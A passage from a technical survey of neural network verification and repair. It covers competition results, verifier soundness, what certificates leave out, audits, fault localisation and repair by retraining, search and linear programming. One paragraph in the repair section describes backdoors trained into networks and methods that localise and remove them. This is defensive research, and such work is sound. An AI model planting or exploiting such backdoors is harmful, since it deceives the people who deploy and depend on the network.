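|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4 thousand | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
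| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs in a fixed state. The time limit also averaged 20 minutes for VGG-16, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers, and properties that simple methods could prove had been removed from the transformer set. A report that a tool has "verified a network with 138 million parameters" therefore means little unless it states which property was proved.

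Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them labels 83.54% of its test images correctly. For 66.04% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the correct label to every image that differs from the original by at most 2/255 per pixel. It ran out of time on another 6.58%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Across all six networks in the benchmark, it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided.

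### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one. But nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that claims a violation to prove it. They run the network on that tool's counterexample and accept the claim if the output breaks the property.

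Rounding complicates this check. Because computers round numbers, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by up to a small tolerance. For example, the two-neuron network satisfies the property that f(x) is at least -0.98 on [0, 0.98]. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 0.98005 counts as inside the interval, and its output of -0.98005 is too low. Under that rule, a tool that proves the property and a tool that refutes it would both be right. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

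Running the network cannot confirm a claimed proof, because even a million inputs from X without a violation would leave other inputs untested. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, a tool that answers "proven" earns full points whether or not it had good grounds for the answer.

SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and answers "proven" if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", since an input between the samples may produce a more extreme output. The organisers still counted 204 of these answers as correct, and most probably are.

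The results for vision transformers are harder to interpret. A tool called ACT reported that it had proven all 200 properties, mostly in a little over a second each, while α,β-CROWN came next with 123. No tool found a counterexample. All 200 properties may hold, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a long PGD search found a counterexample. They warn that, for the same reason, the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's full score could therefore reflect either a great advance or a mistake.

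The organisers counted 955 wrong answers from a tool called Agate, whose developer attributes them to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Seven other tools gave 180 wrong answers in total, and five gave none. The published counts do not separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples, so they do not show how often the tools gave false proofs.

### Testing the verifiers

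People can test a verifier, like any other program, on questions with known answers. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, a set of questions containing counterexamples placed where PGD has difficulty finding them. A verifier that answers "proven" to a question with a counterexample is unsound. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 questions and got the other one wrong, which was its only wrong answer in the main track. Without the penalty for that answer, the team would have placed first on its own benchmark.

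Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, take the opposite approach by building networks that provably satisfy a robustness property. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same number s plus different constants, and computes ReLU(s + b) - ReLU(s + c), where b is greater than c. This difference is never negative, but a verifier that treats the two neurons as independent may compute a negative lower bound, which is the same mistake that interval arithmetic made with Q. With thousands of such pairs, the errors add up, while the correct answer stays the same.

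Another construction begins with a layer that turns every input in X into the same internal value, so the network's output is constant on X no matter how many layers follow. The only wrong answer a verifier can give on these networks is to claim a violation, so testing with them can reveal false alarms but not false proofs. Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug.

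A verifier can also test its bounds while it runs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that its internal values lie within the computed bounds. If a verifier computed a lower bound of -0.9 for f on [0.5, 1.5], evaluating f at x = 1.2 would give -1 and reveal the error. Dijkstra's remark applies to all of these methods, since they can show that a verifier is unsound but not that it is sound.

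### Proofs that a small program can check

A stronger remedy is to have the verifier output its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. For Q, the proof consists of the split at x = 1 and one calculation for each side. If x is at most 1, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is -x, which is at least -1. If x is 1 or more, the output is -x + (x - 1) = -1. The two cases cover every x, so the output is never below -1.2. The checker only has to confirm the arithmetic and that no case is missing. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split.

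The same idea works for large ReLU networks because each fully split case is a system of linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, if such a system has no solution, some weighted sum of its inequalities gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ -0.2. The verifier records the weights, and the checker computes the sum. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, built this into Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They reported that it produced proofs for almost all of their ACAS Xu queries with little extra work.

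Proofs can be very long. A proof may need a separate contradiction for each of millions of cases, whereas a counterexample is a single input. Complexity theorists do not expect every true property of a ReLU network to have a short proof.

VNN-COMP does not yet require entrants to produce proofs. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require one for every claim that a property holds. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. If it produced a checkable proof for each result, users would not have to decide how far to trust code that a language model wrote.

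### What a certificate leaves out

Even a correctly checked certificate covers only one function f_θ, one set X and one set Y. The most obvious gap is behaviour that no property describes. Verifiers had been proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks for nine years when VNN-COMP 2026 added the monotonic_acasxu benchmark, with 50 new properties. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The earlier certificates for these networks remained valid, but they had never covered the new properties.

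Supporters of verification answer that people can write more properties, and are making that easier to do. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the language in which users state properties for verifiers. The old version allowed one network with one input and one output. The new one can refer to hidden layers, and to several networks or several runs of the same network, so a user can require, for example, that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. This is a good answer where experts can write what they want as a property, as in collision avoidance, but it does not help with a requirement like "label every squirrel correctly", which nobody can write that way.

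A certificate also does not cover inputs outside X, and X is often tiny. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, X only allows a robot's camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a robot driving across a room immediately leaves all of these regions. In the sentence classification benchmark, X is a box around the numerical codes of one sentence and several rewordings. Another rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that computes the codes.

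Engineers can make X, the set of inputs a proof covers, more useful in several ways. For controllers with few inputs, X can be the whole range of states in which the system operates. VNN-COMP has 12 such questions about networks with up to 6 inputs, and three tools decided all of them. For images, engineers can put a second network, which generates realistic distortions, in front of the classifier, so that X contains every picture sheared by up to some amount. The proof then covers real distortions only to the extent that the generator reproduces them. A system can also check during operation whether an input lies in X and switch to a fallback if it does not.

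A proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because verifiers often treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the computer rounds after each step. With real numbers, the two-neuron network f gives -1 for every x above 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so subtracting 1 from 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, and f returns 0. A proof that f is at most -0.98 for all x above 1.5 would therefore be correct for real numbers but wouldn't hold for the program.

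Ordinary inputs cause much smaller rounding errors, and a property that holds by a wide margin will usually still hold despite them. A verifier can also round its own bounds outward to include these errors, and PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. Roy and colleagues let the user declare which kind of number a network uses, so that this is no longer a hidden assumption of the tool, but the verifier still has to account for how those numbers are rounded. Roy and colleagues also point out that ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

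The verified file may not be the one that runs. The old property language allowed only one network, so users merged several networks into a single file for verification and then deployed the separate files. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, the designers replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network because verifiers could not handle the step that chooses between the small ones, and a certificate for the larger network does not apply to the original tree.

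Finally, a proof about a network alone does not cover the physical system around it. The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found came from many advisories in succession. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) argues that analyzing the network without the system it controls (open-loop analysis) is not enough to establish that the system is safe.

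One proposal is to derive the network's property from a proof about the physics. Engineers first prove, from equations of motion, that a vehicle stays safe forever if its controller always picks an action from a certain permitted set. A verifier then proves that the network always picks from that set. Together, the two proofs cover an unlimited number of consecutive decisions. Other tools follow the network and the vehicle forward step by step, usually for a limited time.

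Both methods assume the equations are accurate. If the real aircraft responds more slowly than the model assumes, or a sensor reports the wrong distance, the proof does not cover the real aircraft. Simplifying the physics to suit the verifier adds to this risk. A VNN-COMP benchmark on the stability of a small drone replaces the drone's equations of motion with a neural network that approximates them. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties and refuted the other 12, but all 80 results apply to the approximation rather than the original equations.

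## Why finding an error does not remove it

When Katz and colleagues found an input on which ACAS Xu network N2,9 violates property 8, they left the network's parameters as they were. After the discovery, the network still gave the forbidden advisory on that input. Testing and verification are the two main forms of post-analysis, which means examining a finished network without changing it, and neither prevents an error by itself. The argument for this has four steps:

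1. The parameters of a deployed network and the program that runs it determine the output for every input.
2. Testing and verification read the parameters or run the program, but change neither.
3. The network therefore handles the same inputs wrongly after the analysis as before it.
4. To prevent a wrong output, someone has to change the network, keep the input away from it, or stop the output before it takes effect.

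It follows that post-analysis prevents errors only if someone does something further with the result.

Some networks, such as language models, choose their output partly at random, so their parameters determine only the probability of each possible answer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 runs on average. Seeing that answer in a test does not make it rarer, because testing does not change the parameters. If users send the same prompt another 1,000 times, the chance of at least one more harmful answer is 1 - 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

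Some systems keep adjusting their parameters while in use and could learn from a failed test. In that case, the test only supplies an example, which the learning process uses to change the network.

The fourth step rests on three conditions that must all hold for a wrong output to do damage. The input has to arrive, the network has to give the wrong output for it, and something or someone has to act on that output. Preventing the damage means removing at least one of these conditions. For the two-neuron network and the input 0.99, an engineer could lower the weight a, refuse all inputs above 0.98, or raise any output below -0.98 to -0.98 before anything uses it. People can also decide that the property was too strict, as they did with φ2, which removes the violation without changing how the aircraft behaves.

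### Where the argument appears

Researchers who work on repair usually argue only briefly that finding an error does not remove it, to explain why their methods are needed. Guidotti (2021), in *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, describes the repair of a network that has been proven faulty as a problem that "appears after verification". Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast the many techniques for finding unsafe behaviour with their own aim of correcting it. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) write in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* that verification can prove that a network respects a property but "cannot fix a network that does not respect it", and that on its own it gives only a yes or a no.

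Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) complain in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* that work on verification does not address what to do when a network fails. They argue that training a replacement can take too much time and computing, and that nothing guarantees the new network is safe. Guidotti similarly argues that retraining a network on its counterexamples produces a different network, which may have new faults.

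These researchers were all developing ways to change networks, so they had a reason to stress what analysis leaves undone. But their argument doesn't depend on whether their methods work. They also don't treat verification as useless, and Dong et al. and Zavatteri et al. both run a verifier inside their own methods.

### When the property holds

If a verifier proves that a network satisfies a property, the network makes no errors that the property covers. The argument that analysis alone does not prevent errors therefore applies only to networks that violate a property and to those for which no verifier can decide whether the property holds.

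A proof shows that a network has a safety property but does not give it that property. The two-neuron network satisfied P2 before anyone checked it. With a proof, people can justify using the network without guarding against violations of the proven property.

In undecided cases, such as the vision transformer questions that α,β-CROWN did not resolve, the engineer has neither a failing input to work on nor a proof to rely on, and so cannot tell whether a precaution is necessary.

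### Refusing to deploy and restricting use

If a company tests a network, dislikes the result and cancels the release, it prevents every error the network would have made in use, without repairing the network. Developers have withheld language models after tests to prevent such errors.

The cancellation, rather than the testing, prevents the errors here. If the company had run the same tests and released the network anyway, the errors would have occurred. In terms of the fourth step, refusing to deploy keeps every input away from the network, including those it would have handled well.

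How much is lost by withdrawing a network depends on what replaces it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an algorithm that Twitter used to crop photos to their "most interesting" part. After publicly acknowledging a problem with it, the company stopped using it for most image previews and showed full images instead. Users lost very little. Withdrawing the ACAS Xu networks would be a greater loss, because the score table they replace was too large for the avionics of the time. Withdrawing a network can even increase the number of errors. If a network misreads 2% of scans and the people who would otherwise read them misread 4%, withdrawing it doubles the number of misread scans.

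Restricting the network's use is a milder form of refusal. The two-neuron network satisfies both of its properties if its inputs stay within [0, 0.98] and [1.5, 2]. The engineer can keep the network for those inputs but needs another way to handle inputs between 0.98 and 1.

A counterexample alone is not enough to draw such a boundary, because a failure at 0.99 does not show where the failures begin. A verifier can help by proving P1 on parts of the interval. Since the verifier cannot prove P1 on all of [0, 1], the engineer halves the interval, keeps the half for which the verifier finds a proof, and halves the other again. After five rounds, the engineer has a proof of P1 on [0, 0.96875] and has given up only 1/32 of the range. This is one of the best uses of verification on a faulty network, but it is practical only for a few inputs, not for hundreds of pixels.

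Someone also has to enforce the restriction. A program can easily check whether a speed lies between two limits, but a rule such as "Do not use this network in fog" is much harder to enforce because nobody has an exact test for how much fog is too much.

### Blocking known failures

One way to handle known errors is to list the inputs on which the network fails and refuse them. This is attractive, and may seem enough, because it requires no change to the network and no understanding of the fault. It is still a further step after finding the errors, so it is consistent with the argument that finding an error does not remove it.

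P1 fails on infinitely many inputs, so blocking 0.99 still leaves it failing on 0.9901. On a computer the number is finite, because 32-bit arithmetic has only about 336,000 numbers between 0.98 and 1, and a list of that length would fit in memory. But with five inputs, each taking that many values in the faulty region, the list would need about 4 × 10^27 entries.

Blocking known errors works even less well for photographs. SqueezeNet, which labelled a fox squirrel a sea lion, correctly classifies only 18% of the images in the Natural Adversarial Examples collection, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur. An engineer could block every image in the collection that the network gets wrong, but the filter would still let through slightly brighter or differently cropped copies and every new photograph of the same kind.

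Blocking a whole region of inputs works better than blocking individual points, but it is the same as restricting the network's use, and it requires knowing where the region ends.

### What audits do to developers

The argument is about a finished network, but developers respond to tests. If a company expects an outside audit, it may train its network more carefully, and if the network does badly in the audit, the company may train a better one.

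The best evidence for this comes from commercial face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018) measured how often products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii misjudged the gender of people in photographs, and published the results by skin type and gender. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the measurements and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the largest improvement, had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for that group. They were behind the other three companies, but without earlier measurements the comparison does not show whether they had improved.

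These large effects show that audits are useful. They still fit the argument, because the audit influenced people, who then replaced the networks. A company's customers continued to get the old errors until it released a new version. Similarly, an audit that developers expect can lead them to train a different network, but it can't improve one they have already finished.

The effect of an audit depends on people, so it can also be limited to the problems they pay attention to. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited, and large disparities in other tasks. It suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors measured. *AI auditing* (2024) observes that auditors rarely present their findings with demands for concrete systemic change. It adds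 that the academic audits with the most visible effects tend to publicly call out a company and get picked up by the press, activists and regulators.

### Debugging a program and debugging a network

Programmers also have to act after a failed test, since finding a bug in ordinary software does not fix it either. But the step from finding to fixing is usually much shorter. Suppose a programmer had written the two-neuron network's function by hand:

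- if x is at most 1, return -x
- otherwise, return -1

For x = 0.99 this program returns -0.99, which violates P1. The programmer can see that the first line produced this result, and can change that line to return the larger of -x and -0.98. The line runs only when x is at most 1, so the change cannot affect P2. The programmer can trace the failed test to the line at fault and tell from that line which other inputs the correction will affect.

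The network has no such line. In f(x) = -a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x - 1), the weight a contributes to the output for every positive input, including all those P2 covers. In a large network, one weight can affect the outputs for a vast number of unrelated images. Sun, Sun and colleagues point out in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) that a wrong decision can easily be the collective result of all the neurons, and that treating all of them as responsible is unlikely to help fix it.

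Sotoudeh and Thakur show how far the effects of changing one weight can spread, using a network that computes the same function as f between 0 and 2. They double the weight on x in one neuron, which changes ReLU(x - 1) to ReLU(2x - 1). The neuron now switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, and every output above that point changes to x - 1. The new network happens to satisfy P1, but its output at 1.5 has risen from -1 to 0.5, far above the limit in P2.

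A counterexample also gives little guidance about which weight to change. At x = 0.99 the second neuron receives -0.01 and outputs zero, so a small change to that neuron does not affect the output, but a small change to the weight a does. An engineer who studied only this input would conclude that a is the weight to adjust. The most convenient correction, however, is in the second neuron. The worked example otherwise keeps the 1 inside that neuron's ReLU fixed, but changing it to 0.98 makes the network output exactly -0.98 for every x above 0.98, which satisfies both P1 and P2.

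Ordinary software also has faults of this kind, such as a check that the programmer forgot to write, but a program's lines have purposes that someone can look up or ask about. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the decision logic of traditional software is in its source code, whereas that of a trained network depends on its structure, training data, training settings and software framework. Training also involves chance, so repeating it with the same settings can produce a slightly different network.

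It is unclear whether a misbehaving network contains a fault. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) raise this question in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* because people introduce faults into code, while a network's mistakes emerge from training and its developers expect some of them. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time may be as accurate as its developers intended.

Complexity theory gives another reason why verification does not lead easily to repair. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but checking a proposed repair requires another verification. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, place repair in the complexity class Σ₂, which theorists believe to be harder than NP. They also remark that verifiers can generate many counterexamples, but that nobody had yet used them to decide how to change the parameters. Their own method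 searches for the parameters directly, but can handle only networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

### Fault localisation

Researchers have tried to supply the missing diagnosis with fault localisation, which ranks the parts of a system by how likely they are to be responsible for a failure. In ordinary software, as *FairFLRep* (2025) explains, a statement is suspicious if many failing tests execute it and few passing tests do. *DeepFault* (2019) applied the same idea to neurons, with an active neuron in place of an executed statement. One measure from software engineering, called Ochiai, gives each neuron the score

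F / √(T · (F + P)),

where T is the number of failing tests, and F and P are the numbers of failing and passing tests in which the neuron is active.

Suppose a tester checks P1 at 0.5 and 0.99, and P2 at 1.5 and 2. Only the test at 0.99 fails. The first neuron is active in all four tests and scores 1/√4 = 0.5, while the second is inactive in the failing test and scores 0. The first neuron therefore ranks higher, even though the convenient correction is in the second.

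Some tools look instead for faults in the training set-up, such as an unsuitable learning rate (the size of each training step) or too few neurons in a layer. People make these mistakes, so finding them is closer to ordinary debugging. Humbatova and colleagues tested four such tools on real and artificially inserted faults. The best average recall (the share of true faults that a tool identified) was 0.31, and the best precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 0.23.

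Those scores partly understated the tools' performance, because the benchmark accepted only one correction for each fault. Humbatova and colleagues searched for other changes that improved the network at least as much, and when they counted these as correct too, the best tool reached a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.41. Since several different changes may fix a network equally well, it can make little sense to speak of *the* fault in it.

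Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, used GPT-4 to find faults in the training set-up of neural networks, and it achieved an average recall of 0.91. They had expected language models to do well because developers' mistakes in deep learning programs resemble common mistakes in other software. Even after a perfect diagnosis, the developer still has to retrain the network and analyse the new one.

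Other methods look in the trained network for the weights responsible for an error. Arachne, a program by Sohn and colleagues, considers only the weights leading into the last layer. It computes how strongly the error depends on each weight and how much that weight contributes to the output for the failing input. It keeps the weights for which no other candidate scores higher on both measures, and a search algorithm then tries new values for them.

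Sohn and colleagues tested this on three deliberately under-trained image classifiers. On each, they made 30 attempts to correct a single misclassified image. Arachne succeeded in 20% of attempts on pictures of clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. When the search used randomly chosen weights from the same layer, it never succeeded. Localisation clearly helped, but most attempts still failed on two of the three classifiers.

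Newer methods correct more errors. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs a vision transformer in which each feed-forward block, one of the network's repeated parts, has about 4.7 million weights. Besides using Arachne's two measures, the method looks for neurons that are strongly active on misclassified images and whose activity varies differently on those images than on correctly classified ones. On 18 groups of similar mistakes, it corrected an average of 74.7% of the misclassified images, compared with 17.1% for Arachne, and it beat random selection in every group. The groups were small, with 14 to 56 images available for each repair.

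Sun and colleagues' program, CARE, selects which neurons to adjust by intervening on them. It forces each neuron to take particular values, measures the average change in the network's output, and selects the 10% of neurons with the largest effects. In the two-neuron network at x = 0.99, forcing the first neuron to zero changes the output from -0.99 to 0, while forcing the second to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Adjusting the selected neurons reduced the rate at which networks violated safety properties to less than 1%. That may be a great improvement in practice, but a network does not satisfy a property if it violates it on even 0.5% of inputs.

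CARE also works on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and triggers with a particular input pattern. It cut the attacks' success rate from over 98% to less than 1%. It is more natural to think of a backdoor as a fault with a location, because somebody put it there. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which localisation narrows the search in a large backdoored image classifier to one layer, and then to a single weight as a candidate for repair.

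These experiments mostly judge localisation by whether changing the chosen weights fixes the behaviour. That is the right test for someone who only wants a repair, but a successful repair is weak evidence that the fault was in those weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a method for identifying which layers of a language model matter for recalling a fact, and found that its results were unrelated to how well an edit to a given layer changed that fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location, and found that edits at random locations could be as effective as adjusting the whole model.

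In contrast, Arachne and RepTran did much worse with random weights, possibly because their searches are weaker than Wang and Veitch's. Arachne and RepTran try new values without following gradients and stop after a limited number of rounds, so their results depend heavily on which weights are selected at the start. Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location. If this explanation is right, engineers can use localisation to choose where a limited search is likely to succeed, but not to find where the fault is.

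The benefit also varies between models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested localised weight edits as a fix for failures of language-model agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks in several steps. In the Qwen family, the localised edit outperformed ordinary training on the corrections in all three runs, with no loss on a 50-item test of general ability. It failed in the other families in different ways, including complete collapse in two and a gradual loss of retained abilities in another.

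## Repair: changing the network so that the property holds

Fault localisation can suggest which weights to change, but a repair also needs new values for them. Values that only need to satisfy the property can be trivial to find. For example, setting both weights of the two-neuron network to zero makes it output 0 for every input, which satisfies P1 but erases everything the network had learned. The repair problem therefore also minimises J, which measures how undesirable a change is.

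Sotoudeh and Thakur set four demands for a repair method:

- Efficacy: the repaired network is correct on all the faulty inputs in the repair set.
- Generalisation: it is also correct on similar inputs.
- Locality: it behaves as before on dissimilar inputs.
- Efficiency: the repair does not take too much time or computing.

A method can guarantee efficacy because the engineer specifies the repair set exactly. Nobody has an exact definition of "similar", so researchers usually measure generalisation and locality on test inputs they choose. In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur use foggy pictures of handwritten digits as the faulty inputs. They count other foggy digits as similar and clear digits as dissimilar, although a foggy 7 and a clear 7 show the same digit.

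### Points and regions

P1 fails at x = 0.99. Lowering the weight a from 1 to 0.98/0.99, or about 0.9899, is the smallest change to a that corrects this input. The output at 0.99 is then exactly -0.98, but P1 still fails for every x between 0.99 and 1. This is a point repair, which covers a finite list of inputs, here only one. A region repair of P1 has to work for every x in [0, 1].

Repair methods also differ in what they guarantee. A heuristic method changes the network in a way that usually helps, then runs examples to check whether it did. A provable method guarantees that any network it returns satisfies the property. This guarantee matters most when the property covers a region of inputs, because nobody can run every input in the region. When the property covers only a list of points, an engineer can check either kind of repair by running the repaired network on each point.

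### Retraining and fine-tuning

The most obvious repair is to add the failing inputs, with the right answers, to the training data and retrain the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that training even a modest image classifier like SqueezeNet takes days or weeks, and that the original data may be private or lost.

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a small set of examples that includes the failures. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the two-neuron network on the input 0.99, with the size of the violation as the loss. Each step lowers a by 0.99 times the learning rate and doesn't change b, because the second neuron is off. With a learning rate of 0.01, two steps bring a to 0.9802. Training then stops because the output at 0.99 is acceptable, but the output at 1 is -0.9802, so P1 still fails there. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step brings a to 0.901. That satisfies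 P1, but the change is about five times as large as necessary.

Results on real networks vary just as much. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned SqueezeNet on 752 images that classifiers often get wrong, and it learned all of them with both settings they tried. They also fine-tuned N2,9, the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, for 1,000 passes over a sample of points. After 78 minutes it was wrong on 181 of these points, up from 3 before fine-tuning. An engineer cannot tell from a failed run like this whether another learning rate would have worked or whether no repair exists.

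Fine-tuning can also make a network forget what it learned from the original data, which is the main cause of drawdown.

### Searching over suspect weights

Arachne and CARE use localisation to pick out a small set of weights or neurons, then search for better values for that set. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) also combines localisation with a search that does not use gradients. Such a search can try many values quickly when there are few weights to change.

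These programs evaluate a candidate by running it on examples, so they can improve a network greatly, as CARE does, without making the property hold. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that localisation methods are generally fast and scalable, but depend heavily on large amounts of data and cannot handle properties that cover infinitely many inputs. Their speed and scalability make them a reasonable choice where occasional errors are acceptable.

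### Solving for the new weights

A program can treat the new weights as unknowns, write down the conditions they must meet, and give these conditions to a solver instead of trying out values. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) does this for one layer at a time.

NNrepair takes the conditions for the last layer from the correct labels. The correct outputs of neurons in an inner layer are unknown, so NNrepair infers them from examples. It looks for patterns of active and inactive neurons that are typical of correctly classified inputs with a given label. If a misclassified input produces a different pattern, NNrepair treats the neurons that differ as possibly faulty. It then picks the incoming weights that carry more signal on failing inputs than on passing ones, and uses a solver to find small changes that restore the pattern.

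Usman and colleagues demonstrate repair on a tiny classifier that puts the input (1.5, 2) in class 1 instead of class 0. When the classifier correctly outputs 0, the first neuron of its second hidden layer is off and the second is on, but for this input both are on. Changing one weight from -1.5 to -1.9 switches the first neuron off and corrects the output, and the four inputs that were already classified correctly keep their labels.

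For real classifiers, NNrepair solves a separate problem for each label and combines the resulting networks. It improved accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on images from an attacker who had poisoned the training data, and by up to 10.40 points on adversarial images. Accuracy on ordinary images rose by 0.20 points. The solver's answers are exact for the examples it receives, but the activation patterns are regularities observed in data, so the method guarantees nothing about other inputs.

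Goldberger and colleagues (2020) used a verifier to find the smallest change to a layer that corrects the network's outputs on a given list of inputs. The result is guaranteed, but the running time can grow exponentially. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the method had repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days. Repairing the last layer is much easier if no non-linear step follows it.

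### Repairing P1 by linear programming

The weights a and b of the two-neuron network are in such a last layer. For any fixed input, the output is a weighted sum of a and b, such as -1.5a + 0.5b at x = 1.5. A limit on the output is therefore a linear inequality in a and b. Finding the smallest change to the weights that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

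P1 gives infinitely many inequalities, -a·x ≥ -0.98 for every x in [0, 1]. But whatever the value of a, the output on [0, 1] is a straight line, and the lowest point of a straight line on an interval is at one of the ends. Two inequalities are therefore enough:

- At x = 0, the condition is 0 ≥ -0.98, which always holds.
- At x = 1, the condition is -a ≥ -0.98, so a can be at most 0.98.

The smallest change lowers a from 1 to 0.98 and leaves b at 1. The repaired network outputs -0.98x on [0, 1], which is never below -0.98. This proves P1 for the whole interval, so the engineer does not need to run a verifier afterwards.

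If a region contains a bend, the engineer has to split the region there. On [0.5, 1.5] the network is linear from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, so a property has to hold at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these key points. For a network with two inputs, the linear pieces are polygons and the key points are their corners. With n inputs, even a box with no bends has 2^n corners, which limits the method to regions with few dimensions.

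### Why inner weights are harder

Repairing the last layer can only change how the network combines its existing internal signals. If the fault is in those signals, an engineer may have to change an earlier layer.

Let w be the second neuron's weight on x, so that the neuron computes ReLU(w·x - 1). At x = 0.75 the neuron outputs 0 for every w up to 4/3, and 0.75w - 1 for larger w. The output is no longer a linear function of the weight, so a linear program cannot describe it.

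The reason is that w sets both the slope to the right of the bend and the position of the bend, which moves from 1 to 0.5 when w doubles. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. In a deep network, changing one weight can move many bends, and a solver has to work out which neurons will be on or off for each input. Repairing even a single layer with a guarantee is NP-hard.

### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network: an activation copy, which determines which neurons are on for a given input, and a value copy, which then computes the output from the same input. Each neuron in the value copy is on or off according to its counterpart in the activation copy, regardless of the sign of its own input. Both copies start with the same weights, so together they compute the same function as the original network. The repair changes only the value copy, so every bend in that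 function stays where it was.

The difference shows when an engineer raises w from 1 to 2 in the two-neuron network:

| Input x | Original output | Output after changing the ordinary network | Output after changing only the value copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| 0.75 | -0.75 | -0.25 | -0.75 |
| 1.5 | -1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the decoupled network, the second neuron stays off at 0.75 because the activation copy still has its bend at 1. Only the line to the right of the bend changes.

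With the on-off decisions fixed, every layer of the value copy computes weighted sums. If the repair changes the weights of one layer by Δ, the output for an input x is exactly

N(x) + J_x · Δ,

where N(x) is the original output and J_x lists how much the output changes for each unit of change in each weight. In an ordinary network, this formula is only an approximation for small changes. In the value copy it holds for changes of any size, so the program can repair any single layer by linear programming. Changing two layers at once would multiply unknown weights by each other, and the conditions would no longer be linear.

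Region repair works as it did for P1. Because the bends do not move, the program can compute the linear pieces of the original network once and require the property to hold at their corners. Point repair also works for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The value copy then replaces each activation function with its tangent at the point that the activation copy computes.

### When no repair exists

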